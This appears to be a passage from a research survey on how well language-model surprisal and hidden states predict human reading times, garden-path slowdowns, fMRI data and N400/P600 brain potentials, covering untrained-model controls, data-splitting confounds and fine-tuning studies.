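Even a random network can predict reading times, because it always gives the same token the same initial vector, which lets a regression distinguish words. A linear regression on vectors of *D* numbers can assign an independent reading time to about *D* different words. If people read "the" quickly in the training data, the regression can predict that they will read it quickly in new text too. The random layers then mix in information about the preceding tokens, which the regression can also use. Engineers use the same method in reservoir computing, where they leave a large random network unchanged and train only the final readout.

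A larger model has longer vectors, so its regression has more to work with regardless of what the model has learned. Held-out data do not remove this advantage, because differences between words are real and carry over to new text. An untrained copy of the same model has equally long vectors and the same design, so subtracting its score isolates what training adds:

contribution of training = correlation with trained vectors − correlation with untrained vectors

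In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2026) applied this control to three sets of reading times (Natural Stories, Dundee and Provo) and two fMRI datasets. They first reproduced the optimistic result. Across 25 models with up to 66 billion parameters and vectors of 768 to 9,216 numbers, larger models predicted the human data significantly better in three of the five datasets.

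Lin and colleagues then compared trained and untrained versions of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at four depths. The untrained models' predictions also improved with size, at every depth in four of the five datasets. Training contributed less as the models grew. This decline was significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset and depth, and the other six showed the same trend. On Provo and both fMRI datasets, the contribution fell to about zero at a few billion parameters. For the models of up to 66 billion parameters, they made this comparison only at the final layer. The decline there was significant on Natural Stories reading times and Provo, and weaker on Dundee.

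Ridge regression gave the same pattern. A ceiling effect cannot explain the decline on Natural Stories reading times either, since even the best models were far below the highest possible correlation. The contribution of training mostly levelled off between steps 1,000 and 4,000 of 143,000, close to where Pythia's surprisal fits reading times best.

"Inverse scaling" has a narrower meaning here than it does for surprisal. Vectors from larger trained models still generally predicted the human data better than those from smaller ones, but their lead over untrained vectors of the same length was smaller. Lin and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a substantial mismatch between large models and human sentence processing. Subtracting the untrained vectors' correlation from the trained vectors' correlation does not establish that, because two sets of vectors can reach the same correlation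 by capturing different aspects of the human data. A regression containing both sets would be needed to find out what the trained vectors add.

The baseline for reading times contained only the word's position in the sentence, so both kinds of vector could improve predictions just by carrying information about word length and frequency. The ten Natural Stories probably contain fewer distinct words than the largest Pythia model's vectors have dimensions (5,120). A large untrained model may therefore predict reading times well mostly by identifying words, which would leave little for training to add. Lin and colleagues also cite a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who kept the number of predictors constant by selecting the same number of units from every model and found no effect of model size in either direction.

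Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked on the 2021 study, reached a similar view of the reading-time results. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, they found that several kinds of untrained model predicted the Natural Stories reading times well above chance. They moved these results to the supplement and wrote that the fit was unlikely to be related to how the models represent the text.

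### Neighbouring sentences and simple confounds

The way the data were divided was a further problem for the brain scores. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the three brain datasets from the 2021 study. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned samples to the training and test data at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the response to the third sentence of a passage is easier to predict if the first, second and fourth are in the training data.

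To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a predictor that encoded only which passage, sentence or story each sample came from and which samples were close together, with no information about the language itself. With the random division, it did at least as well as GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, this predictor necessarily scored zero, while GPT-2 XL still predicted some of the brain responses. But among models that use context, those better at next-word prediction no longer had reliably higher scores.

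How the data were divided also changed which layers looked most brain-like. In the dataset with short passages, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL did best when the data were divided randomly, while the middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. This choice, which most of the affected studies did not report, could therefore reverse a claim about where in a model humanlike processing occurs.

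Position in the text and the number of words per sample accounted for more than 98% of what untrained GPT-2 XL explained. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) explain in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* why a random network contains this information. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to its input, so sentences at the same place in a passage get similar states even without training. A function in the first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so the sum of a sentence's token vectors grows with its length. Random vectors for single words contain no information about position, which may be why Schrimpf and colleagues' control scored so low.

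Position and word count accounted for over 80% of the variance explained by trained GPT-2 XL, with fixed word vectors also included in one dataset. Some of that variance may still reflect language, because a sentence's position is related to its content. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets, which are small enough to put large models at a disadvantage. Studies with longer stories and more data per person often find that models that are better at predicting the next word also fit brain responses better.

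Stricter tests on other recordings have also given weaker results. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared model vectors with controls such as random vectors of the same length and the model's own vectors shifted in time. The model vectors improved on a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but never beat both the baseline and the best control. However, few independent recordings met all the test's requirements, so this is weak evidence that no real relationship exists. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that model vectors predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But surprisal did not reproduce how the fit varied across layers, which counts against next-word prediction as the main reason for the match.

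### Information that the model may not use

If a model's hidden-state vectors predict reading times for new text better than suitable controls do, they contain information correlated with reading time that a linear regression can recover. This supports the weakest kind of interpretability claim, that certain information is present at a certain layer. If an untrained copy of the model predicts reading times equally well, the information is still present, but the result is not evidence of anything the model learned.

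The fit does not show that the model uses the information that predicts reading times. The regression's weights are fitted to human data, while the model's later layers process the state with their own weights. For example, long words take longer to read, so the regression can predict reading times better by using any numbers in the state that distinguish long words from short ones, whether or not the model needs word length to predict the next token. In the extreme case, the states of the untrained networks predict reading times even though the networks' next-token predictions are essentially random. To find out whether a trained model uses the information, researchers need a causal intervention on the state.

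## Garden-path sentences and the cost of rereading

Garden-path sentences are too rare in ordinary prose to affect a model's overall fit much, so researchers test them separately. They pair each one with an unambiguous control sentence that differs by a word or two, or by a comma. The garden-path effect is the extra time people take to read the same words in the ambiguous version.

### Three ambiguities

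*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people for three standard types of garden-path sentence, with 24 pairs of each type. The table shows one pair per type. The words in brackets appear only in the control sentence. Each slowdown is the average over all pairs of its type, measured at the word after the disambiguating one (here "relatively"), where the effect was largest.

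| Type | Example | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase or sentence (NP/S) | The girl found (that) the lamb remained relatively calm | 64 ms |
| Noun phrase or nothing (NP/Z) | When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained relatively calm | 150 ms |
| Main verb or reduced relative (MV/RR) | The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 202 ms |

The "found" example works like the hiker sentence, with "remained" in place of "was". In the second example, "attacked" has no object and "the lamb" begins the main clause, but readers take the lamb to be the victim. In the "fed" example, somebody fed lamb to the girl and "remained" is the main verb, but readers think the girl is feeding the lamb.

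Some sentences were much harder than others of the same type. The slowdown in the NP/Z pairs ranged from 59 to 258 milliseconds, and only about two thirds of the NP/S pairs showed a clear slowdown.

Some comprehension questions tested whether participants had resolved the ambiguity, such as whether the girl fed the lamb. Participants answered 44% of these questions correctly for the MV/RR sentences and 37% for the NP/Z sentences, compared with 91% of questions about ordinary sentences. Many readers evidently kept the wrong interpretation to the end, so the slowdown cannot simply be the time they took to find the right one.

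The experiment also included sentences with an agreement error, such as "the doctors stops working". These slowed readers by 57 milliseconds, much less than the NP/Z and MV/RR sentences did, so an ungrammatical word alone does not produce the largest slowdowns. This may be because a garden-path sentence has a correct analysis for readers to look for, whereas a sentence with an agreement error has none and its meaning is usually clear anyway.

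### Predicting the slowdown from ordinary sentences

According to surprisal theory, each bit of surprisal costs the same amount of time in easy and hard sentences. Researchers can therefore estimate the slope on ordinary sentences and use it to predict the garden-path effect:

predicted slowdown = slope × (surprisal in the garden-path sentence − surprisal in the control)

The actual regressions also include the surprisal of the preceding words, to allow for spillover. Participants read 40 ordinary sentences from the Provo corpus mixed in with the difficult ones, so the slope comes from the same people doing the same task.

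*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified version of the calculation for the MV/RR sentences. In GPT-2, the surprisal of the disambiguating word and the two words after it is about 4 bits higher in the garden-path version. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, the predicted slowdown is about 8 milliseconds, but people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read those three words.

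Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and an older recurrent network. Both correctly predicted that people would slow down in the garden-path sentences, but they greatly underestimated the slowdown and ranked the three types in the wrong order. Surprisal also explained only part of the variation between individual sentences.

One possible explanation for this is that readers do extra work that surprisal does not measure, such as going back to build a new analysis of the sentence, which psycholinguists call reanalysis. Another is that the surprisal theory is right but the models' probabilities are wrong, because "remained" is much less predictable for a person than for GPT-2. Self-paced reading gives only one time per word, so it cannot easily separate the two explanations.

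### Forward reading and rereading

Timkey and colleagues repeated the experiment with eye tracking, using the same sentences and 368 readers. Their measure of forward reading time excludes trials in which the eyes jumped back from the word. Regressive go-past time covers only those trials and includes the rereading that followed.

The models behind the 409 sets of surprisal estimates included Pythia models at 19 points in training, GPT-2, recurrent networks, models that explicitly represent sentence structure, and models that retain only some of the earlier words. The table compares the observed garden-path effects, averaged over the three sentence types, with the closest prediction from any model family. The 95% intervals for the observed effects are in brackets.

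| Measure | Word | Observed increase | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | disambiguating | 17 ms (6 to 27) | 12 ms |
| Forward reading time | next | 16 ms (6 to 26) | 12 ms |
| Rate of jumps back | disambiguating | 92% (69 to 118) | 8% |
| Rate of jumps back | next | 102% (79 to 126) | 21% |
| Regressive go-past time | disambiguating | 313 ms (218 to 406) | 29 ms |
| Regressive go-past time | next | 584 ms (441 to 712) | 29 ms |

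Surprisal predicted nearly all of the slowdown in garden-path sentences when readers carried on, but almost none of it when they went back. Even the time spent on a word just before a jump back was 51 milliseconds longer in the garden-path sentences, while surprisal predicted an increase of only 6 milliseconds.

The match for forward reading is less exact than it looks, because the observed effects are small and uncertain. A prediction of 8 milliseconds would also have fallen within the interval. In the MV/RR sentences, forward reading time on the word after the disambiguating one rose by 33 milliseconds, three times as much as GPT-2 predicted. But the gap for rereading is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

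Models with more parameters and more training data did not close the gap. They consistently predicted smaller garden-path effects, in line with inverse scaling on ordinary text. Building sentence structures or forgetting into the models made little difference.

Timkey and colleagues argue that their results count against the idea that the models' probabilities are simply wrong, because a model that greatly underestimated how unexpected the disambiguating word is should also underpredict forward reading time. They conclude that surprisal accounts for the routine effort of reading a word, while the large slowdowns occur only on some trials, when readers fail to fit the word into the sentence.

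However, separating trials by what the reader did next could itself contribute to this pattern. A reader who already half expected the correct analysis would find "remained" less surprising and would be more likely to read on, so the forward trials may contain more of the readers who were hardly misled. Averages over all trials generally led to the same conclusions about the models, but they cannot show whether readers in the two kinds of trial had the same expectations.

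### How much surprisal would it take?

Timkey and colleagues also calculated how large the difference in surprisal would have to be to account for the rereading. They used the most favourable slope they could justify, 12.4 milliseconds per bit, and aimed only for the lower end of the observed effect on the word after the disambiguating one, which they put at 419 milliseconds:

419 ms ÷ 12.4 ms per bit ≈ 34 bits

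A difference of 34 bits would make the word about 17 billion times less probable in the garden-path sentence than in the control. The model with this slope gave no word in the experimental sentences a surprisal higher than 25 bits. Even if a word had 25 bits of surprisal in the garden-path sentence and none in the control, the predicted effect at 12.4 milliseconds per bit would be only 310 milliseconds.

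The figure of 419 milliseconds does not match the main results, which report an interval starting at 441 milliseconds. The required difference is about 36 bits at 441 milliseconds and 47 bits at the average effect of 584 milliseconds. By using 419, the published calculation slightly understates the difference that surprisal theory requires.

The calculation assumes that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. If it rose more steeply at high values, fewer bits would be enough to produce the same delay. To test the assumption, the researchers compared disambiguating words with words in ordinary sentences that had the same GPT-2 surprisal and a similar position. For words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, regressive go-past time averaged 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. Differences in word length and frequency did not explain the gap.

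No curve that predicts reading time from GPT-2's surprisal alone can produce both averages, whatever its shape. But the experiment cannot rule out that two words with 13 bits of surprisal for GPT-2 have very different surprisals for a reader.

### Surprisal from earlier and later layers

Early layers often fit ordinary reading better than the output does, so they might also better predict the slowdown on garden-path sentences. Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues tested this in *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (2026), using the self-paced reading data from the 2,000 participants. They used the logit lens to calculate surprisal at every layer of 19 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. They then estimated the slopes on the ordinary sentences and used them to predict the slowdown on the disambiguating word and the next one.

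Later layers came closer to the human slowdown than earlier ones, but every layer of every model underestimated it. A check with the tuned lens gave much the same result.

In the early layers, the surprisal of the disambiguating word was almost the same in both versions of a sentence. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that these layers rely mainly on nearby words. In "The girl fed the lamb remained" and "The girl who was fed the lamb remained", the words just before "remained" are identical. A model that uses only "the lamb" would not give "remained" a lower probability in the first sentence. This is a problem for the view that early layers model human reading in general, since people clearly respond to the difference.

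The researchers then tested which layer's surprisal best fitted reading times in different parts of the sentences. Around the disambiguating word of the garden-path sentences, later layers usually fitted better, with a positive correlation between layer number and fit in 54 of 57 combinations of model and sentence type. For Pythia 12B, the correlation around that word was 0.88 in the MV/RR sentences and −0.83 in the controls.

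They interpret this as people usually reading shallowly, like the early layers, and switching to deeper processing when a sentence becomes difficult. The evidence for a switch is mixed, though. For the NP/Z sentences, the correlation was also positive in the unambiguous controls for 11 of the 19 models, so the advantage of later layers in these sentences is not specific to ambiguity. A transformer also does not switch between shallow and deep processing, since every word passes through all its layers.

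Reading difficulty may also depend on how much a model's prediction changes between its first layer and its last. Measures of this change improved the fit to reading times for most sentence types, but the predicted slowdown for garden-path sentences was still under 10 milliseconds.

### Do models keep too many analyses in mind?

Another possible cause is that a model can keep many analyses of a sentence open, while a person may keep only one or a few. The probability of the next word is an average over the analyses, weighted by how likely each one is:

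*p*(word) = sum over analyses of *p*(analysis) × *p*(word | analysis)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The girl fed the lamb" a model gives 95% to the analysis in which the girl feeds the lamb and 5% to the one in which somebody feeds the girl. Suppose also that "remained" has a probability of 0.0001 under the first analysis, which is wrong, and 0.01 under the second, which is right. Its overall probability is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0006, which gives a surprisal of 10.7 bits. If the model drops the right analysis, the probability falls to 0.0001 and the surprisal rises to 13.3 bits.

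Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict the structure of the sentence along with its words, so they could set how many analyses the model kept at each word, from 1 to 1,000. They trained 20 such models. In an extreme condition, they removed every analysis except those consistent with the wrong interpretation.

Keeping fewer analyses increased the garden-path effect, which was usually largest with 2 to 10 analyses. But the effect was smallest with only one, because that analysis was often poor even in the control sentences, so the disambiguating word was unexpected in both versions. The predicted slowdowns were far too small at every setting, including the one that forced the model to keep the wrong interpretation.

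The invented numbers show how this can happen, since dropping the right analysis adds only 2.6 bits of surprisal, or about 5 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds per bit. The probability that the model gives to "remained" under the wrong analysis limits the effect. A strict grammar would make this probability zero and the surprisal infinite, because "The girl gave the lamb remained calm" is not a sentence, but a neural network gives some probability to almost anything. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the number of analyses does not explain the difference between these models and people, but it is weaker evidence about a reader who treats the disambiguating word as nearly impossible.

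The garden-path results also conflicted with those for ordinary sentences, where surprisal fitted reading times better when the models kept more analyses, with most of the improvement reached by about 25. If people could keep only a fixed number of analyses, the same number should give the best fit for both kinds of sentence.

### Measuring the change in structure

Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, replaced surprisal with a measure of how much the reader's beliefs about sentence structure change. They trained a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to give a probability to every possible structure for the whole sentence when it has seen only the first few words. Comparing these probabilities before and after "remained" gives the size of the update:

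*D* = 1/(*α* − 1) × log (sum over structures of *p*(after) × (*p*(after) ÷ *p*(before))^(*α* − 1))

As *α* approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Higher values of *α* give more weight to structures whose probability has risen sharply. These structures contain no words, so the update can be much smaller than the surprisal. After "The dog chased the", both "cat" and "table" lead to the same structure and a similar update, although "table" is far more surprising.

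The slowdowns predicted from this measure had the right order, with NP/S easiest and MV/RR hardest, whereas ordinary surprisal predicted the same slowdown for both. Predictions also came closer to the human slowdown as *α* increased, which the researchers take as a sign that readers respond mainly to changes in the most likely analyses. The predicted slowdowns were still too small, even when the regression slope was estimated from reading times on the garden-path sentences themselves. The measure was also no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences of the same type were harder.

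This is some evidence that readers have difficulty because they must revise the sentence's structure, but it doesn't show whether revision is a separate process. The measure would show a large change in either of two cases: a reader could update probabilities over many structures at once, or abandon one structure and build another.

### Fine-tuning a model on garden-path sentences

Yoshida and colleagues asked whether surprisal alone could account for the slowdown if a language model's probabilities were different. They further trained, or fine-tuned, three sizes of GPT-2 on the self-paced reading times for the garden-path sentences and their controls.

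At each step, they estimated the slopes on words outside the disambiguating region, used them to predict the reading times of all the words, and adjusted the model to reduce

average of (observed time − predicted time)² + *λ* × (slopes − original slopes)²

The slopes come from words that the ambiguity does not affect, so the model can predict a long reading time for "remained" only by giving it a higher surprisal. The second term prevents the model from changing the slopes instead. In preliminary experiments without it, the model lowered the surprisal of other words, which made the slope steeper and inflated the predictions for the disambiguating region.

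To check that the models were not just memorising sentences, the researchers held out one pair of each type, trained them on pairs with none of the same ambiguous verbs or disambiguating words, and repeated this 23 times. The table gives the share of the human slowdown that GPT-2 small captured on the word after the disambiguating one in the held-out sentences.

| Type | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
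|---|---|---|
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% |
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% |

The fine-tuned models also put the three types in the right order, so a measure of structural change is not the only way to get that order. They fitted self-paced reading times in three collections of ordinary text (Natural Stories, UCL and the Brown corpus) better than they had before fine-tuning. But the models lost some general ability. GPT-2 small's perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80, and its accuracy on a test of English grammar fell from 82% to 80%.

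The models' training carried over to other types of sentence. After training on MV/RR sentences alone, GPT-2 small predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for NP/S, up from 9.6, and 48.9 for NP/Z, up from 18.1. If the original predictions were 19% and 15% of the human slowdowns, the new ones are roughly 100% and 40%. So the model learned something that applies beyond one construction, though it may have been as broad as treating any unexpected main verb as much less likely.

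This is a strong reply to the claim that no language model can account for garden-path effects through surprisal. It is weaker evidence about readers, because the fine-tuned probabilities come from the reading times they are supposed to explain. For the same reason, it is hard to say what result could count against surprisal theory.

### Relative clauses

Yoshida and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on a difficulty that many researchers attribute to memory, because the result for garden-path sentences would mean little if fine-tuning could make surprisal fit any kind of reading difficulty. In "The bus driver that followed the kids", the bus driver is the subject of "followed" (a subject relative clause). In "The bus driver that the kids followed", the bus driver is the object (an object relative clause). Object relative clauses are generally harder to read.

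Surprisal theory predicts the extra difficulty at "the kids", where the reader discovers that the bus driver is not the subject. When the reader reaches "followed", a verb is quite predictable. Memory-based theories predict the difficulty at the verb, because the reader then has to connect it with the bus driver, several words back. In self-paced reading, the slowdown appeared at the verb.

The fine-tuned models largely failed to reproduce how much people slow down at the verb in object relative clauses. Before fine-tuning, the models predicted that people would read the verb faster in these clauses. Afterwards, they predicted a slowdown, but even the best model, GPT-2 large, predicted only 22% of the human effect. Fine-tuning also worsened the models' fit to ordinary text in most cases and lowered GPT-2 small's accuracy on the grammar test from 82% to 78%.

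The method therefore cannot fit everything, at least with this amount of data. But the two experiments are not fully comparable. For the relative clauses, the researchers deliberately left the surprisal of preceding words out of the regression, so the model had to put the whole effect on the verb. Huang and colleagues point out that some of the slowdown at the verb may be spillover from the noun phrase just before it.

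The eye-tracking data support that caution. In object relative clauses, readers' forward reading time on "the" was 17 milliseconds longer, close to the 14 that GPT-2 predicted. Readers also jumped back 109% more often from "the" and 154% more often from the noun, but slightly less often from the verb. Much of the difficulty therefore appeared where surprisal theory predicts it, although the models underestimated the jumps back here too, predicting increases of at most 36% from "the" and 24% from the noun. The failure of fine-tuning at the verb is better evidence of the method's limits than of what causes the difficulty.

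### Is a reanalysis process missing?

Researchers who believe in a separate reanalysis process can point to the eye-tracking results. For every kind of model tested, the same set of probabilities predicts forward reading fairly well and rereading very badly. A process that starts only when the reader cannot fit a word into the sentence would explain why the longest delays occur on some trials and not on others. It might involve resolving a conflict between two interpretations, retrieving earlier words from memory or building a new analysis after the reader has discarded the right one. The data do not show which of these happens, and they do not rule out that some other set of probabilities could predict the rereading.

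Defenders of surprisal theory can reply that the failure of existing models is weak evidence about what all possible models would predict. Their evidence, however, comes from self-paced reading, which mixes trials that would have led to rereading with trials that would not. Eye-tracking data would be a harder test for the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning increased the predicted slowdown in self-paced reading by a factor of about 4 to 10. If the predictions for forward reading time grew by the same factor, they would rise from 12 milliseconds to between 50 and 120, far above the observed 17. The slopes could change enough to prevent this, so somebody would have to run the comparison.

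The two accounts may also both be right. Yoshida and colleagues note that surprisal theory can describe how much processing a word requires without specifying the mental steps, and reanalysis could be one of those steps. The accounts conflict if surprisal theory also claims that readers hold the competing structures in mind, each with its own probability. In that case, readers already have the right structure in mind when they reach "remained" and don't need to build it.

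The gap between the slowdown predicted from surprisal and the slowdown in human readers is limited evidence about how a language model processes these sentences internally. A transformer could keep both analyses of "The girl fed the lamb" active from the start, or favour one and revise it in later layers, and give "remained" the same surprisal either way. The fine-tuning experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities, because the researchers did not examine what had changed inside the models. Distinguishing between them requires identifying the features that are active before and after the disambiguating word, and changing those features to see whether the prediction changes.

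## The N400 and P600 brain potentials

A long reading time shows that a word was hard to process, but not why. Event-related potentials (ERPs) provide more information, because a word can affect the N400, the P600, both or neither. In *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) discuss a German experiment by Delogu and colleagues (2019) that separates the N400 from the P600. Each text in the experiment ended with "Before long, he opened the menu".

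| First sentence | N400 to "menu" | P600 to "menu" |
|---|---|---|
| John entered the restaurant | baseline | baseline |
| John left the restaurant | no larger | larger |
| John entered the apartment | larger | larger after a correction |

People do not expect someone to open a menu after leaving a restaurant. The word "menu" produced a larger P600 after "left" than after "entered", but not a larger N400, apparently because "restaurant" and "menu" are so closely associated. A language model gives "menu" a single surprisal value in each text. These values cannot match both results, because surprisal would have to be higher after "left" to match the P600 and the same in both texts to match the N400.

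The correction in the last row is necessary because the two responses have opposite polarity and overlap in time, so they can cancel at the scalp. After "apartment", the N400 lasted long enough to hide the P600 at most electrodes. The P600 appeared when researchers removed the effect of association with a regression.

### What the two responses may reflect

On one account, the N400 reflects the effort of accessing a word's meaning in memory, which is easier when the context has already activated part of that meaning. On another, it reflects the effort of integrating the meaning into the sentence. On a third, it reflects prediction error, the difference between what the reader expected and the word that appeared.

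The menu experiment fits the access account best, since "restaurant" brings menus to mind whether John is arriving or leaving. If the N400 reflected integration, it should have been larger after "left". Prediction error could explain the result only if the reader's expectations at that moment ignored the difference between entering and leaving. Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, also cite evidence that a helpful context reduces the N400 but a violated prediction does not increase it. They conclude that the N400 measures only how poorly the reader had predicted the word that appeared. Surprisal also depends only on the word that appeared.

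Researchers first linked the P600 to grammar. On the reanalysis account, it reflects building a new structure for the sentence, which readers may also do when they reread. But "The hearty meal was devouring", which is grammatical but odd in meaning, also produces a P600. On the repair account, readers assume that the writer meant "devoured" and correct the sentence. Krieger and colleagues favour retrieval-integration theory, in which the N400 reflects retrieving a word's meaning and the P600 reflects integrating that meaning into the interpretation of the utterance.

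If the N400 reflects access, a model could fit it just by learning which words tend to occur together. If it reflects integration, the same fit would suggest that the model's probabilities depend on what the sentence means.

### Where surprisal matches the N400

Frank and colleagues (2015) used the sentences from novels in the UCL corpus. They computed surprisal with an n-gram model, a recurrent network and a grammar with explicit phrase structure, and compared it with six ERP components. Surprisal was strongly related to the N400, and the recurrent network predicted the N400 better than the grammar did. They found no effect on the P600, but de Varda and colleagues (2023) later found a P600 effect in the same data using surprisal from GPT models.

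*So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) found that surprisal predicted the N400 better than cloze probability, which is based on human guesses. The analysis left out words that nobody had guessed, so the result is not simply due to cloze probabilities of zero.

Words that are unlikely in ordinary text are often implausible and unrelated to the context, so a correlation cannot show which of these properties matters. Michaelov and Bergen therefore ran the sentences from eleven published experiments through two recurrent networks and checked whether each experimental change that affected the N400 also affected surprisal.

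It usually did. For example, after "The student is going to the library to borrow a", the N400 was smallest for "book", larger for the related word "page", and largest for "sofa" and "hook". Surprisal had the same order in both networks. The main failures were these:

| Comparison | N400 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| "Few prosecutors accuse defendants" and "Most prosecutors accuse defendants" | larger after "few" | no reliable difference |
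| "The murder had been witnessing" and "The murder had been witnessed" | no reliable difference | higher for "witnessing" |
| "entrusted the recipe carrots" and "entrusted the recipe to carrots" | no reliable difference | higher without "to" |
| "The aunt heard that he" and "The aunt heard that she" | no reliable difference | higher for "he" |

In the first comparison, the networks missed how "few" changes what is typical. In the other three, problems with grammar or with who did what increased surprisal but not the N400. In other experiments, errors like "witnessing" and the missing "to" increased the P600, so the increases in surprisal that did not match the N400 might correspond to this later response.

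### Model size

Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Revenge of the Fallen?*, compared 14 models with roughly 130 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Larger models fitted the N400 significantly better in four of six datasets. The trend mostly reversed for reading times, which larger models fitted significantly worse in four of six datasets.

One possible reason is that the N400 comes later and may reflect more of the context than a gaze duration can. But Maze responses are also slow, and larger models fitted Maze times on Natural Stories worse. The difference also isn't simply between brain and behaviour, since Lin and Schuler found that larger models' surprisal fitted fMRI data worse.

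The texts may matter more. All six N400 datasets used sentences written to vary in predictability, while most of the reading-time datasets used ordinary prose. The exception was Brothers and Kuperberg's self-paced reading experiment, which also used specially written sentences, and better models fitted its reading times better. The names and rare words that large models predict too well may matter less in sentences built around a contrast like "book" and "sofa". However, this explanation rests on one reading experiment, which also differed from the others in measuring the total reading time for three words.

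The 14 models included transformers and two newer kinds of recurrent model, Mamba and RWKV. Unlike a transformer, a recurrent model compresses the context into a state of fixed size. A recurrent model fit best in every N400 dataset, although the differences between designs were mostly small. Models that handle context quite differently can therefore fit the N400 about equally well, so a good fit does not show which method a model uses.

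A model can also fit the N400 better without understanding the text better. Krieger and colleagues tested three German models, with 176 million, 876 million and 13 billion parameters. The smallest gave "menu" almost the same surprisal whether John had entered or left the restaurant, which matched the N400. The largest gave it a higher surprisal after "left", which makes more sense but predicts an N400 difference that people did not show.

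In another experiment, the text mentioned a tourist several times before somebody "dismissed", "weighed" or "signed" the tourist. The repetition kept the N400 the same for all three verbs, while the P600 grew as the sentences became less plausible. The two larger models wrongly predicted a larger N400 for the odd sentences. All three models predicted a larger P600 for them, but none predicted the further increase from "weighed" to "signed".

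Krieger and colleagues conclude that the P600 is the better measure of how unexpected a word really is, and that better language models should fit it more closely. Their evidence for the second point is mixed. The largest model had the best overall fit to the P600 in two experiments, and the smallest had the best fit in the third. No model reproduced the P600 pattern for "menu", even after the correction for overlap. The largest model was also trained on over 30 times as much German text, so size was not the only difference.

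### Splitting surprisal in two

Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, propose that surprisal measures the total effort and that each of the two brain responses reflects part of it. In their account, people first form a rough impression of what they have read, biased towards what they expected, and only then work out what the text literally says.

Chow and colleagues (2016) tested sentences that reverse the usual roles, such as "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served", where the customer serves the waitress. The verb produced a larger P600 but no larger N400. According to Li and Futrell's theory, the reader at first takes the sentence to mean that the waitress served the customer.

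To calculate this, one lists possible versions *w* of the sentence and gives each a prior probability *p*₀(*w*) from a language model. Each version also has a distance *d*(*w*, *x*) from the actual input *x*, which combines differences in spelling, word order and meaning. The rough impression is a compromise between the two:

*p*_λ(*w*) = *p*₀(*w*) × *e*^(−λ*d*(*w*, *x*)) ÷ *Z*

*Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The parameter *λ* sets the depth of processing. At zero, readers ignore the input and keep their prior expectations, and as *λ* grows, only the literal version survives. Shallow surprisal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rough impression and the prior, and deep surprisal is the rest:

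shallow surprisal = sum over versions of *p*_λ(*w*) × log₂ (*p*_λ(*w*) ÷ *p*₀(*w*))

deep surprisal = surprisal − shallow surprisal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only two versions are the normal one, with a prior of 63/64, and the literal, reversed one, with a prior of 1/64. The surprisal of the input is then 6 bits. The versions differ only in the order of two words, and the distance term multiplies the normal version's prior by 1/21. This gives 3/64 for the normal version and 1/64 for the literal one, which become 75% and 25% after dividing by *Z*. The shallow surprisal is 0.75 × log₂ (0.75 ÷ (63/64)) + 0.25 × log₂ (0.25 ÷ (1/64)), or about 0.7 bits.

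Now suppose the sentence has the normal roles but ends in "evaporated". The expected version, with "served", is far from the input in both spelling and meaning, so the distance term multiplies it by 1/6,300.

| Ending | Surprisal | Literal version in the rough impression | Shallow surprisal | Deep surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed roles | 6 bits | 25% | 0.7 bits | 5.3 bits |
| Unrelated word | 6 bits | 99% | 5.9 bits | 0.1 bits |

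The theory therefore predicts mainly a P600 for the reversed sentence and mainly an N400 for the unrelated word, although both have the same surprisal.

In their simulations, Li and Futrell took the priors from GPT-2 and used GPT-3 to generate ten corrections of each sentence as the alternative versions. They used the two parts to predict the responses on individual trials in three experiments. The table gives *t*-values, which are significant here above about 2 or below about −2. A negative value for the N400 means a larger response.

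| Experiment | N400: shallow part | N400: undivided surprisal | P600: deep part | P600: undivided surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role reversals and substituted words | −2.17 | −2.10 | 2.14 | 1.54 |
| Words swapped between clauses and substituted words | −2.60 | −1.80 | 1.55 | 1.15 |
| Errors such as "an amusing antidote" for "anecdote" | −7.32 | −6.71 | 2.79 | −0.54 |

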